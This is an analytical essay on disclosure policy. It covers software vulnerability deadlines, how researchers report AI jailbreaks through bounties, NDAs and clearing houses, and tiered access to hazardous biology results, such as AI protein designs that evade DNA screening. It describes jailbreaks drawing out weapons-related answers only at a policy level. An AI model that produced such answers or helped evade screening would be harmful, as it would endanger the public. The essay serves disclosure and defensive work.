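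Google's researchers came to the same view after letting vendors decide when to publish for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Setting their own deadline then caused friction with vendors. In 2015 Google published a flaw before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha", according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Project Zero added its 14-day extension in February of that year. The team says it did so after vendors complained about cases such as a patch that was due two days after the deadline.

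### Why the date gives an outsider leverage

Without a deadline, a vendor loses little by waiting, because its users carry the risk without knowing it. Once the finder sets a deadline, the vendor knows exactly when customers and journalists will learn that it left a known flaw open. The finder can publish without a court order or anyone's permission. Stanton Glantz had the same power over Brown & Williamson once the library was ready to publish, and in coordinated disclosure the finder just delays using it.

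Project Zero rarely has to carry out its threat to publish a flaw before it is fixed. Between February 2015 and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws that vendors fixed or let run past the deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks, which left 60, or about 3%, that became public without a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team also keeps the threat credible by seldom making exceptions. It had extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in processor chips, for which it allowed 216 days.

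These figures come from the people who designed the deadline, and there is no control group. Software companies may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over those from finders who set no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. A team at Google also faces less legal risk from vendors than a freelance researcher does. Still, the same researchers got much worse results when vendors chose the date, which is hard to explain unless the deadline helped.

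Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but Project Zero argues that it makes little difference in the short run. The team says a typical report covers only one of several flaws that an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another way in. This argument depends on the remaining work being difficult, and AI has made that work easier.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it, as part of a trial introduced in Willis (2025). Its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline. In early November 2026, the list included several reports sent to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. The team argues that such an entry has no practical use to an attacker, since all complex software has flaws. An AI critic could publish a similar entry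 for a jailbreak, listing the developer, the model, the date and the number of days without a fix. Mentioning biological weapons in the entry would add a small attention hazard.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw. Usually this is the vendor. Nobody can fix the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix will exist by the deadline. CERT/CC allows more time when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, but no such extension would be long enough to develop a vaccine.

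Finally, secrecy has to end on a date when the finder may disclose the problem and doing so will cause little harm. This is broadly possible for a patched software flaw or a blocked jailbreak, but not for a correct answer about a weapon.

The length of the embargo also depends on a guess that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. If the chance that somebody does is 1 in 1,000 each day, the chance over 90 days is about 9%, so a long embargo adds little risk. If the daily chance is 1 in 100, the total rises to about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. These daily rates are invented, but they show how a waiting period that was sensible for human researchers can become reckless once thousands of people have the same AI tool.

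### The rush of 2026

That spring, AI models began finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. In June, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Many of the other reports were recent, and some may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

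Secrecy also became harder to keep. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with distributors of the Linux operating system so that they could prepare fixes together. Other people had found the same flaw independently, and the embargo collapsed within hours. According to the article, AI needed half an hour to work backwards from a fix to an attack on people who hadn't installed it, a job that used to take experienced specialists days.

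Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software, argued over whether embargoes still made sense. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, began the discussion on a security mailing list in April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He described a process with a 90-day limit that was "bursting at the seams", and was tempted to assume that anything one person found with a language model, others could find too. Coopersmith (2026) noted in May that maintainers elsewhere, including some who work on the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. Bachmeyer (2026) went further and argued that maintainers should refuse embargoes on flaws found with language models and fix them in the open, since they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Greg (2026) replied that dropping the embargo turns every report into an emergency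 without reducing the work, and that constant interruptions slow the fixing down.

In November two of the largest finders of software flaws announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and called the old timetable "clearly insufficient". Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero's deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027.

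Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich thinks the extra 30 days for installing a patch no longer serve a purpose, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once and the delay misleads users into thinking it is still secret. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich's argument is stronger when the software is open source, because anyone can read the patch, and when attackers have good AI tools. Waiting may still keep the details from careless amateurs.

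Shorter deadlines help only if vendors can meet them. CERT/CC has long maintained that 45 days is hard for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. It reached that view before maintainers could use AI to write fixes, and Anthropic now sends a proposed fix with its reports where it can. If fixing flaws speeds up as much as finding them has, 30 days may be more than enough. Otherwise, many more flaws will become public while users are still exposed.

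A finder can also lose leverage by not enforcing its own deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Vendors who see a deadline pass without consequences have less reason to respect the next one, though Anthropic may have been sparing overworked maintainers. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious overdue flaws and promised that from January it would publish any still unfixed, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) avoids the problem by committing to no fixed timetable. OpenAI normally publishes with the vendor's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor is unresponsive or the public interest requires it.

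### Where to report a dangerous model

Someone who finds that a chatbot will help with a weapon has far fewer established ways to report it than someone who finds a software flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws of any kind. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI.

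Even the disclosure policies that mentioned AI often excluded reports of dangerous model behaviour. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful output, and 12 excluded them. But the policies nearly always accepted reports of familiar security problems, such as an AI product that lets one customer read another's data.

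Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 proactive companies tell finders where to send AI reports, though some pay nothing for them. The 115 silent companies have a policy that does not address AI, and the 103 restrictive ones either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. The count probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a silent company may accept an AI report under its general rules, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done, and outsiders cannot see the terms of private programmes. Large model developers did better than average, with only 8% lacking a channel. The data end in August 2025, so they miss changes made in the following year.

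OpenAI excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. The argument about sessions is fair for security in the narrow sense, since the user of a jailbroken chatbot has not broken into anyone's account. But it overlooks people who don't use the chatbot and could be harmed by a weapon it helped someone build. The argument about fixing is only half right, because a developer can usually block the reported jailbreak even though it can seldom stop them all.

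*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens to people who try to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and has submitted jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Both have a stake in the issue, but they have seen more of the reporting channels than most people.

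Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reportedly exclude jailbreaks from any reporting programmes they have. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but cannot describe the method that produced it or find out whether anyone read the complaint. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence of extremely dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply.

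Legal caution may explain some of this silence. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which could help people who later sue it for negligence. The law therefore gives developers a reason to ignore reports. In software, publication counters that incentive, because a vendor that ignores a report still has to answer for the flaw when it is made public 45 or 90 days later.

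### Bounties that buy silence

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both run bounty programmes. To join, researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal findings without the developer's consent. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", unless the company agrees. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

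Neither embargo has an end date. If a company took six months to fix a serious flaw, the participant who found it would need the company's permission to tell a legislator about the delay. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, but the agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

The developer also grades how severe the reported problem is, which affects what it pays and how quickly it acts. The finder often cannot see the grading criteria, and one company may give its top grade to a problem that another considers minor. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade low. FAR.AI's experience suggests that a good reputation in the field helps only a little. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute its severity ratings, set their own repair schedules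 and don't guarantee to act on a finding.

Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently from those for biological weapons. After the US government suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, produced these better terms, and the sequence of events supports them. Answers about biological weapons stay dangerous, which would justify keeping those answers secret permanently, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't reveal that a jailbreak existed a year after it was fixed.

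Even policies that are friendlier to researchers may let the company decide when they can publish. Anthropic's policy on HackerOne, a website that manages bug reports for companies, supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. Yet Anthropic sets a deadline of 30 or 45 days when it finds flaws in other people's software. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to publish flaws in other companies' software in the public interest, but does not give participants in its own bug bounty the same right.

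### Secrecy for the public and secrecy for the company

Developers have a reasonable case for NDAs, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it. If a researcher posts a powerful jailbreak before the company has blocked it, anyone can use it to collect dangerous answers. Developers can add that even a blocked jailbreak may still work on a rival's model, or help someone find a variation that works on their own. An NDA also keeps the least cautious of many testers from deciding for everyone what gets published. Sometimes outside organisations ask for confidentiality. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that when Anthropic gave partners early access to a model that was very good at finding software flaws, the partners themselves first asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later relaxed the agreements so that partners could share more of what they learned.

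Whether an NDA protects the public or mainly the developer's reputation depends on how much the information it covers would help an attacker, and whether it would still help after the repair. An NDA that covers working jailbreaks and the model's answers about weapons protects the public. But once the developer has blocked a jailbreak, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that it existed, how serious the experts judged it, or how many days the repair took. Keeping these facts secret mainly protects the developer's reputation, since customers, insurers and legislators could use them to compare companies.

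A ban on warning others can make the public less safe. If a jailbreak also works on three rival models and the finder can't tell their developers, those models stay unprotected. Governments also cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. The present agreements make no clear distinction between telling a rival's safety team and publishing the flaw online.

Strict terms may also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it, possibly for no pay. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that rejected participants would have no recourse and that outsiders would have no responsible route. A few forum comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away. Testers who stay away can still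 post their findings on social media, which is full disclosure, or sell them. Anthropic has warned that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious finder may turn to the black market.

### Protection for people who test in good faith

Deliberately asking a chatbot for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a tester risks losing the account or being sued. In software, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. But if a security programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover someone who tests for them.

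Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers that includes legal wording for developers to adopt. The company would promise not to take legal action against a tester unless there was evidence that the tester had broken its rules for researchers. A company can waive only its own claims, so testers would still be subject to criminal law and to rules on weapons information. This problem is severe for child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing the evidence, or sending it to the company, can be a crime. Few reporting systems include guidance for people who find such material.

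### Clearing houses for AI findings

The same 2025 proposal would create an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, modelled on the coordinators that already exist for software. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report stating which system they tested, how to reproduce the problem and how often it occurs. The centre would send the report to every affected company and handle requests for more time. It would also set a waiting period before sensitive flaws are published, giving outsiders a deadline that the developer does not control. The researchers were planning a prototype website and talking to partners about a pilot of the centre when Myers described the project for Stanford University in *A framework to report AI's flaws*.

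Several of the same researchers released the website, an open-source reporting tool called FLARE-AI, on July 1, 2026. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and anyone reporting a flaw that affected several developers had to fill in a different form for each. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

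In the FLARE-AI reporting tool, the finder states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and then sees only the questions that apply. Six fields are required. The finder can download the finished report or choose which developers, coordinators and databases receive it, and the tool keeps no central copy. The tool does not handle reports involving child abuse material and instead directs the finder to the proper authorities.

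FLARE-AI can also send a report to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. This could bring reports of dangerous chatbot answers to an institution that has set publication deadlines since 2000. So far, however, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and developers remain free to ignore the reports they receive.

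Sending a report to many recipients also carries risks. Project Zero normally refuses to share its findings with third parties during an embargo, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep one. A clearing house for weapons-related findings would need to give each recipient only the information it needs. For example, a rival developer needs the jailbreak but not the model's answers, and a health ministry may need neither.

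*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where there may be no bug to fix, because a model that is good at designing pathogens may be working as its makers intended. The paper proposes that a coordinator in the US government receive evidence of such abilities from developers and independent researchers, and pass it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for the consequences. In one of its examples, an improved open-source biology tool turns out to be a real help in designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, but the government can track what it makes possible and gradually develop countermeasures.

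This plan gives the finding to people who can reduce the harm in other ways, which partly solves the problem that the developer may be unable to provide a fix. It does less for an outside critic who wants to put pressure on a company, because it aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears anything, and an agency could continue to keep a finding secret. The plan also built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

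Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearing house in August 2026. The one they proposed would accept reports year-round, vet the people who submit them, and grade severity against a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund the bounties. After a limited embargo, finders could publish their work and take credit for it. The clearing house would publish the number of jailbreaks it had received for each model, their severity and how long the fixes took.

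Their proposals for individual developers would take less time. NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could warn governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would hear appeals. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Developers have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which may get a fix to several companies without public disclosure.

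The law could set deadlines where the people who find flaws cannot. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act was due to require reports of software flaws and security incidents from September 11, 2026, in stages at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A similar duty for dangerous model behaviour would stop developers from protecting themselves by leaving reports unanswered, though regulators might not share the reports they receive.

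Someone who finds a weapons-related weakness in a model cannot publish everything when a deadline passes, as finders of software flaws do. At most, a clearing house could safely threaten to announce that a named model has had a serious, confirmed weakness for 45 days and that its developer has not fixed it. If the model were still on sale, attackers would learn even from this announcement which product to try, so the clearing house might have to leave out the type of weapon. A developer would probably fear such a notice less than a software company fears a full technical report, but more than an email it can ignore.

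## Releasing hazardous biology findings in tiers

When no patch can make a biology finding safe to publish, the usual substitute for an embargo is tiered access, in which everyone can read a summary but only vetted people get the hazardous detail. Someone has to decide who qualifies, guard the detail and pay for the work. In 2012 the US government failed to set up such a system in time for two papers on bird flu, and the journals printed both in full.

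### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, and until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers before publication.

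The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions, so that the world would know H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work and make such a virus. It had never asked for such cuts before. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and supported open publication. NIH (2012), which funded the H5N1 studies, pointed out that the board's recommendation was not binding.

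According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider printing redacted versions, but only if flu researchers and health officials could get the omitted details. That condition was reasonable because an official who monitors flu in poultry needs to know which mutations to look for, and the mutations were among the details the board wanted to cut.

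In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts together in Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they agreed unanimously that nobody could set up a system for sharing the cut material quickly. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) adds that complex national and international law was one obstacle. The group favoured publishing everything after a delay, but the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the studies, did not support that. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the group was likely to oppose restrictions anyway, because scientists dominated it and the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus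 samples.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as holding back health information and would cooperate less on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's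 paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, and searching for laboratory mutations might distract officials from those that arise in nature.

At the March meeting, officials told the board that they were still looking for a sharing system. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and cuts that would keep the details from health officials as well as attackers, and could not choose the compromise it had originally wanted. The lack of a system may not have decided the vote, since the majority's stated reasons were mostly about the science. Both camps urged the government to build a sharing system before the next case.

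Later that year the board listed four features that would justify restricting a flu paper: the research produces a virus that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and a person could misuse the work with little extra information and ordinary skills and equipment. A chatbot's correct answer to one planning problem would often lack the last feature, but a full transcript that guided a novice through every stage would come much closer to having it. The board admitted that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments" and left the design of a sharing system to others.

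*Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (National Academies, 2025) describes a workshop where Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors handle papers with hazardous findings case by case and lack "a good general solution". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that sharing research only with legitimate users would be ideal but is extremely hard to do. She also warned that barriers to research can do harm, saying that scientists know too little about H5N1, which now circulates in birds and cows, partly because research on it has been so difficult.

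### The Microsoft study and its gatekeeper

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper that withheld some material but came with a working system for sharing it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the sequence of a dangerous protein. In the paper, Microsoft researchers found in computer tests that AI protein-design tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not be sure that the new versions would work.

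Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team at first treated the finding like a software flaw. The team worked in secret for ten months with partners including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, helped develop patches for the screening software, and published only after the patches were in wide use. The patches did not make all of the evidence safe, however. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that some of the study's tools and data could help a person design sequences that evade the screening, or probe it for weaknesses.

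The company consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted less published. The team published the paper, sorted the remaining data and code into several tiers by how dangerous they were, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

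A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves the request, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material, then receives it. IBBIS can release a tier to the public once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The company believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted tiered access for hazardous information.

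Running a tiered system is expensive for a small organisation. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. One was an unnamed small international body whose material closely matches the Microsoft study's. It had already spent staff time on the system and expected to spend more on checking each applicant, as well as legal fees for user agreements and export controls, the laws that limit what people may send abroad. It had no standard agreement to copy and little guidance on how strict to be with each tier.

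The scheme has been in use since 2025, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested the patched software on a harder version of the problem. Two of the four programs performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. IBBIS also vets anyone who requests the follow-up's supplementary data. Neither Microsoft's account nor the follow-up reports how many people have applied for the material, how many IBBIS turned down or how long a decision takes. Outsiders can therefore see that a journal will accept the arrangement, but not whether a sceptical scientist can get the data. In the case of the follow-up, IBBIS also controls access to evidence for a study it helped to produce.

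Microsoft could pay for the endowment and had the cooperation of the companies whose software it had bypassed, advantages that most critics of AI developers lack. Employees of several of these companies co-authored the follow-up. The field is also building a permanent channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium, founded in 2024, whose members took part in the response to the Microsoft study. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on those used in computer security and is setting up a standing group to connect testers with the people who maintain the software.

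Biologists are also becoming more willing to restrict data. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to control access to a narrow set of data, such as records that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. They want most biological data to stay open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the plan's authors, said legitimate researchers should have the sensitive data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

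### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Microsoft team devised its tiers for one study, but the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, has proposed tiers for any test of what an AI model can do in biology. The first tier is public. The second is for "trusted networks" of experts and agencies, and the third is for the few parties who can act on the information, such as the model's developer or a security agency. In the table below, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to score models.

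| Item | Who should see it | Can the result change this? | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Everyone | No | State it without revealing the threat model |
| Scientific domain | Everyone | No | Name the general field |
| Outline of the methods | Everyone | No | Give the type of test; for a benchmark, add one question with hazardous words removed |
| Methods of public benchmarks | Everyone | No | Publish in full |
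| Participants | Everyone | No | Describe their training in biology and experience with the model |
| Models tested | Everyone | Yes | Name them, but do not draw attention to a badly guarded one |
| Sample tasks | Everyone | Yes | Publish harmless ones |
| Method of analysis | Everyone | Yes | Explain enough for readers to assess the numbers |
| Main findings | Everyone | Yes | Give accuracy, human scores and the overall level of risk |
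| Public benchmark results | Everyone | No | Publish in full |
| Limitations | Everyone | No | Discuss bias, statistical power and how far the results apply |
| Full threat models | Trusted networks | Yes | Keep the most severe mostly private |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | No | Keep those of uplift studies here or private |
| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks | Yes | Explain here what harmless proxy tasks imply about real harm |
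| Ways of enhancing the model | Trusted networks | Yes | The hours spent may be public |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Private | Yes | Share more widely after a fix or a set period |
| Training data | Private | No | Withhold data used to improve scores on biology benchmarks |
| Private datasets | Private | No | Share with those who need them for a decision |

A critic who followed the table could still publish a fairly informative report, covering who took part, what kind of test they did, how the critic analysed the results and how large the effect was. The report would leave out why success at the test's harmless tasks suggests success at dangerous ones, because that explanation belongs to the second tier. A single sample question with the dangerous words removed may also make the test look milder than it was.

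The Forum is stricter about weaknesses in a model. It would restrict any statement that a weakness exists to trusted networks, even one that names neither the model nor the method. But it accepts wider disclosure after a preset period, such as 12 months. That is much longer than the 30 to 90 days common in software, but critics can cite it when a developer insists on permanent silence about a jailbreak.

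### Less detail for worse news

Eight of the 18 items can move to another tier depending on what the test finds. Suppose two teams repeat the forty-person experiment described earlier, each with a different chatbot. If one team finds that its chatbot gives no help, some experts the Forum consulted think that team should publish more than usual, because there is no dangerous ability to hide and outsiders need to check a claim of safety. If the other team finds that its chatbot triples people's scores, it may, under the Forum's guidelines, keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only the general result, such as the overall level of risk.

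Publishing the details of a study only when the model looks safe makes sense as a precaution. An attacker learns little from a list of tasks that a chatbot failed, but could use a list of tasks it did well as a guide to what to ask. However, readers can then check only the reassuring studies and have to take the alarming ones on trust. The rule also reveals some of what it is supposed to hide, because a report that contains only a risk level suggests to everyone, including attackers, that the team found something dangerous.

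The Forum's members sell the models under test, and a detailed finding of danger would harm them far more than a detailed finding of safety. That interest does not prove the rule wrong, since the bird-flu board had no products to protect and also let the content of the results determine how much to publish. But the two bodies start from opposite presumptions. The board supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so would create no information or attention hazard. Almost every alarming finding carries some attention hazard, so a critic who applied the Forum's test strictly would nearly always have to withhold something. The board's test is better suited to outside critics because under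 it the person who wants secrecy must explain the danger.

Critics can also publish their study design before they have any results, including the number of participants, the grading method and the score that would count as uplift. These details are harmless, and once they are public, nobody can use a bad result as a reason to withhold them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends registering plans in advance, mainly to stop researchers from adjusting their analysis afterwards.

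### Would a hostile critic count as trusted?

The Frontier Model Forum's examples of members of a trusted network are relevant government agencies, trusted members of the research community, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. Journalists and campaign groups are not mentioned, though these are only examples, and a university scientist who criticises developers might qualify as a trusted researcher. But the Forum offers no test of trustworthiness and no appeal, which in practice leaves the choice to whoever holds the information. That party could exclude its critics, as a tobacco company would probably have excluded Stanton Glantz, a researcher who criticised the industry.

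The holder of hazardous findings has good reasons to exclude some people, because every extra reader might leak the material by accident or on purpose. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with twenty readers. A campaign group may have no secure place to keep dangerous files, and a journalist's job is to publish. But these reasons concern how people handle information, which the holder can check without asking whether those people like the company.

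IBBIS asks about identity, affiliation and purpose, which is closer to such a check. A virologist who thinks that Microsoft exaggerated its results should be able to pass, because Microsoft says the system is partly meant to let others repeat the work. A journalist probably would not pass, because access is meant for scientists who do relevant research. Carter and Butchello recommend that gatekeepers publish their criteria and apply them consistently, so that anyone with a legitimate use can qualify. If checking a company's claims counted as a legitimate use, a hostile expert would have a right to apply.

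Access may still do little for a critic, because a reader who has signed a non-disclosure agreement might find that a public summary is misleading but be unable to explain why. Embedded assessors, whom a developer allows to work inside the company, can face the same restriction. An agreement could instead protect the dangerous details but let the reader publish an opinion on whether those details support the summary.

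A critic who holds dangerous material has to choose the trusted readers. If they are all allies, the developer will call them biased. A neutral gatekeeper would help, but the known deposits in IBBIS's tiered-access scheme come from a well-funded team led by Microsoft, and a campaign group could not offer an endowment. People at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that the laboratories already have the computers, lawyers and vetting staff needed. A government laboratory might make a good gatekeeper for an American critic, but researchers in other countries might not trust it, and the critic would lose control of the evidence.

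An easier method is to let experts consult the material without giving them a copy. Carter and Butchello recommend this for AI tools, which a developer can run on its own computers while users send in questions. The developer can then watch for misuse and revoke access. One national laboratory lets outsiders use its most sensitive systems only on its premises and under supervision. A critic could invite a virologist to read the chatbot's answers on a computer with no internet connection, much as the UCSF library first let people read the tobacco papers one at a time. This would not suit hundreds of readers, but a critic may need only three or four respected experts, including at least one whom the developer cannot call the critic's ally.

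### Putting each refusal on record

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed the review committee for withheld findings in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* in July 2026. The paper also sets out four levels of disclosure. Researchers may publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, share those parts with vetted outsiders, or delay releasing those parts while announcing immediately that they exist. Navaie compares this with medicine, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise a drug. The comparison fits the rosiglitazone case, since Nissen and Wolski needed trial results but did not need to know how to make the drug.

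The committee (the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert) fills in a five-part form for each restriction. They write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the misuse would be, whether removing some of the material or controlling access would reduce the risk, which level of disclosure they chose, and when they will reconsider. If any part of the form is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who signed.

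Anyone affected can challenge the decision on the grounds that it covers too much, the committee was not independent, or the review date has passed. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

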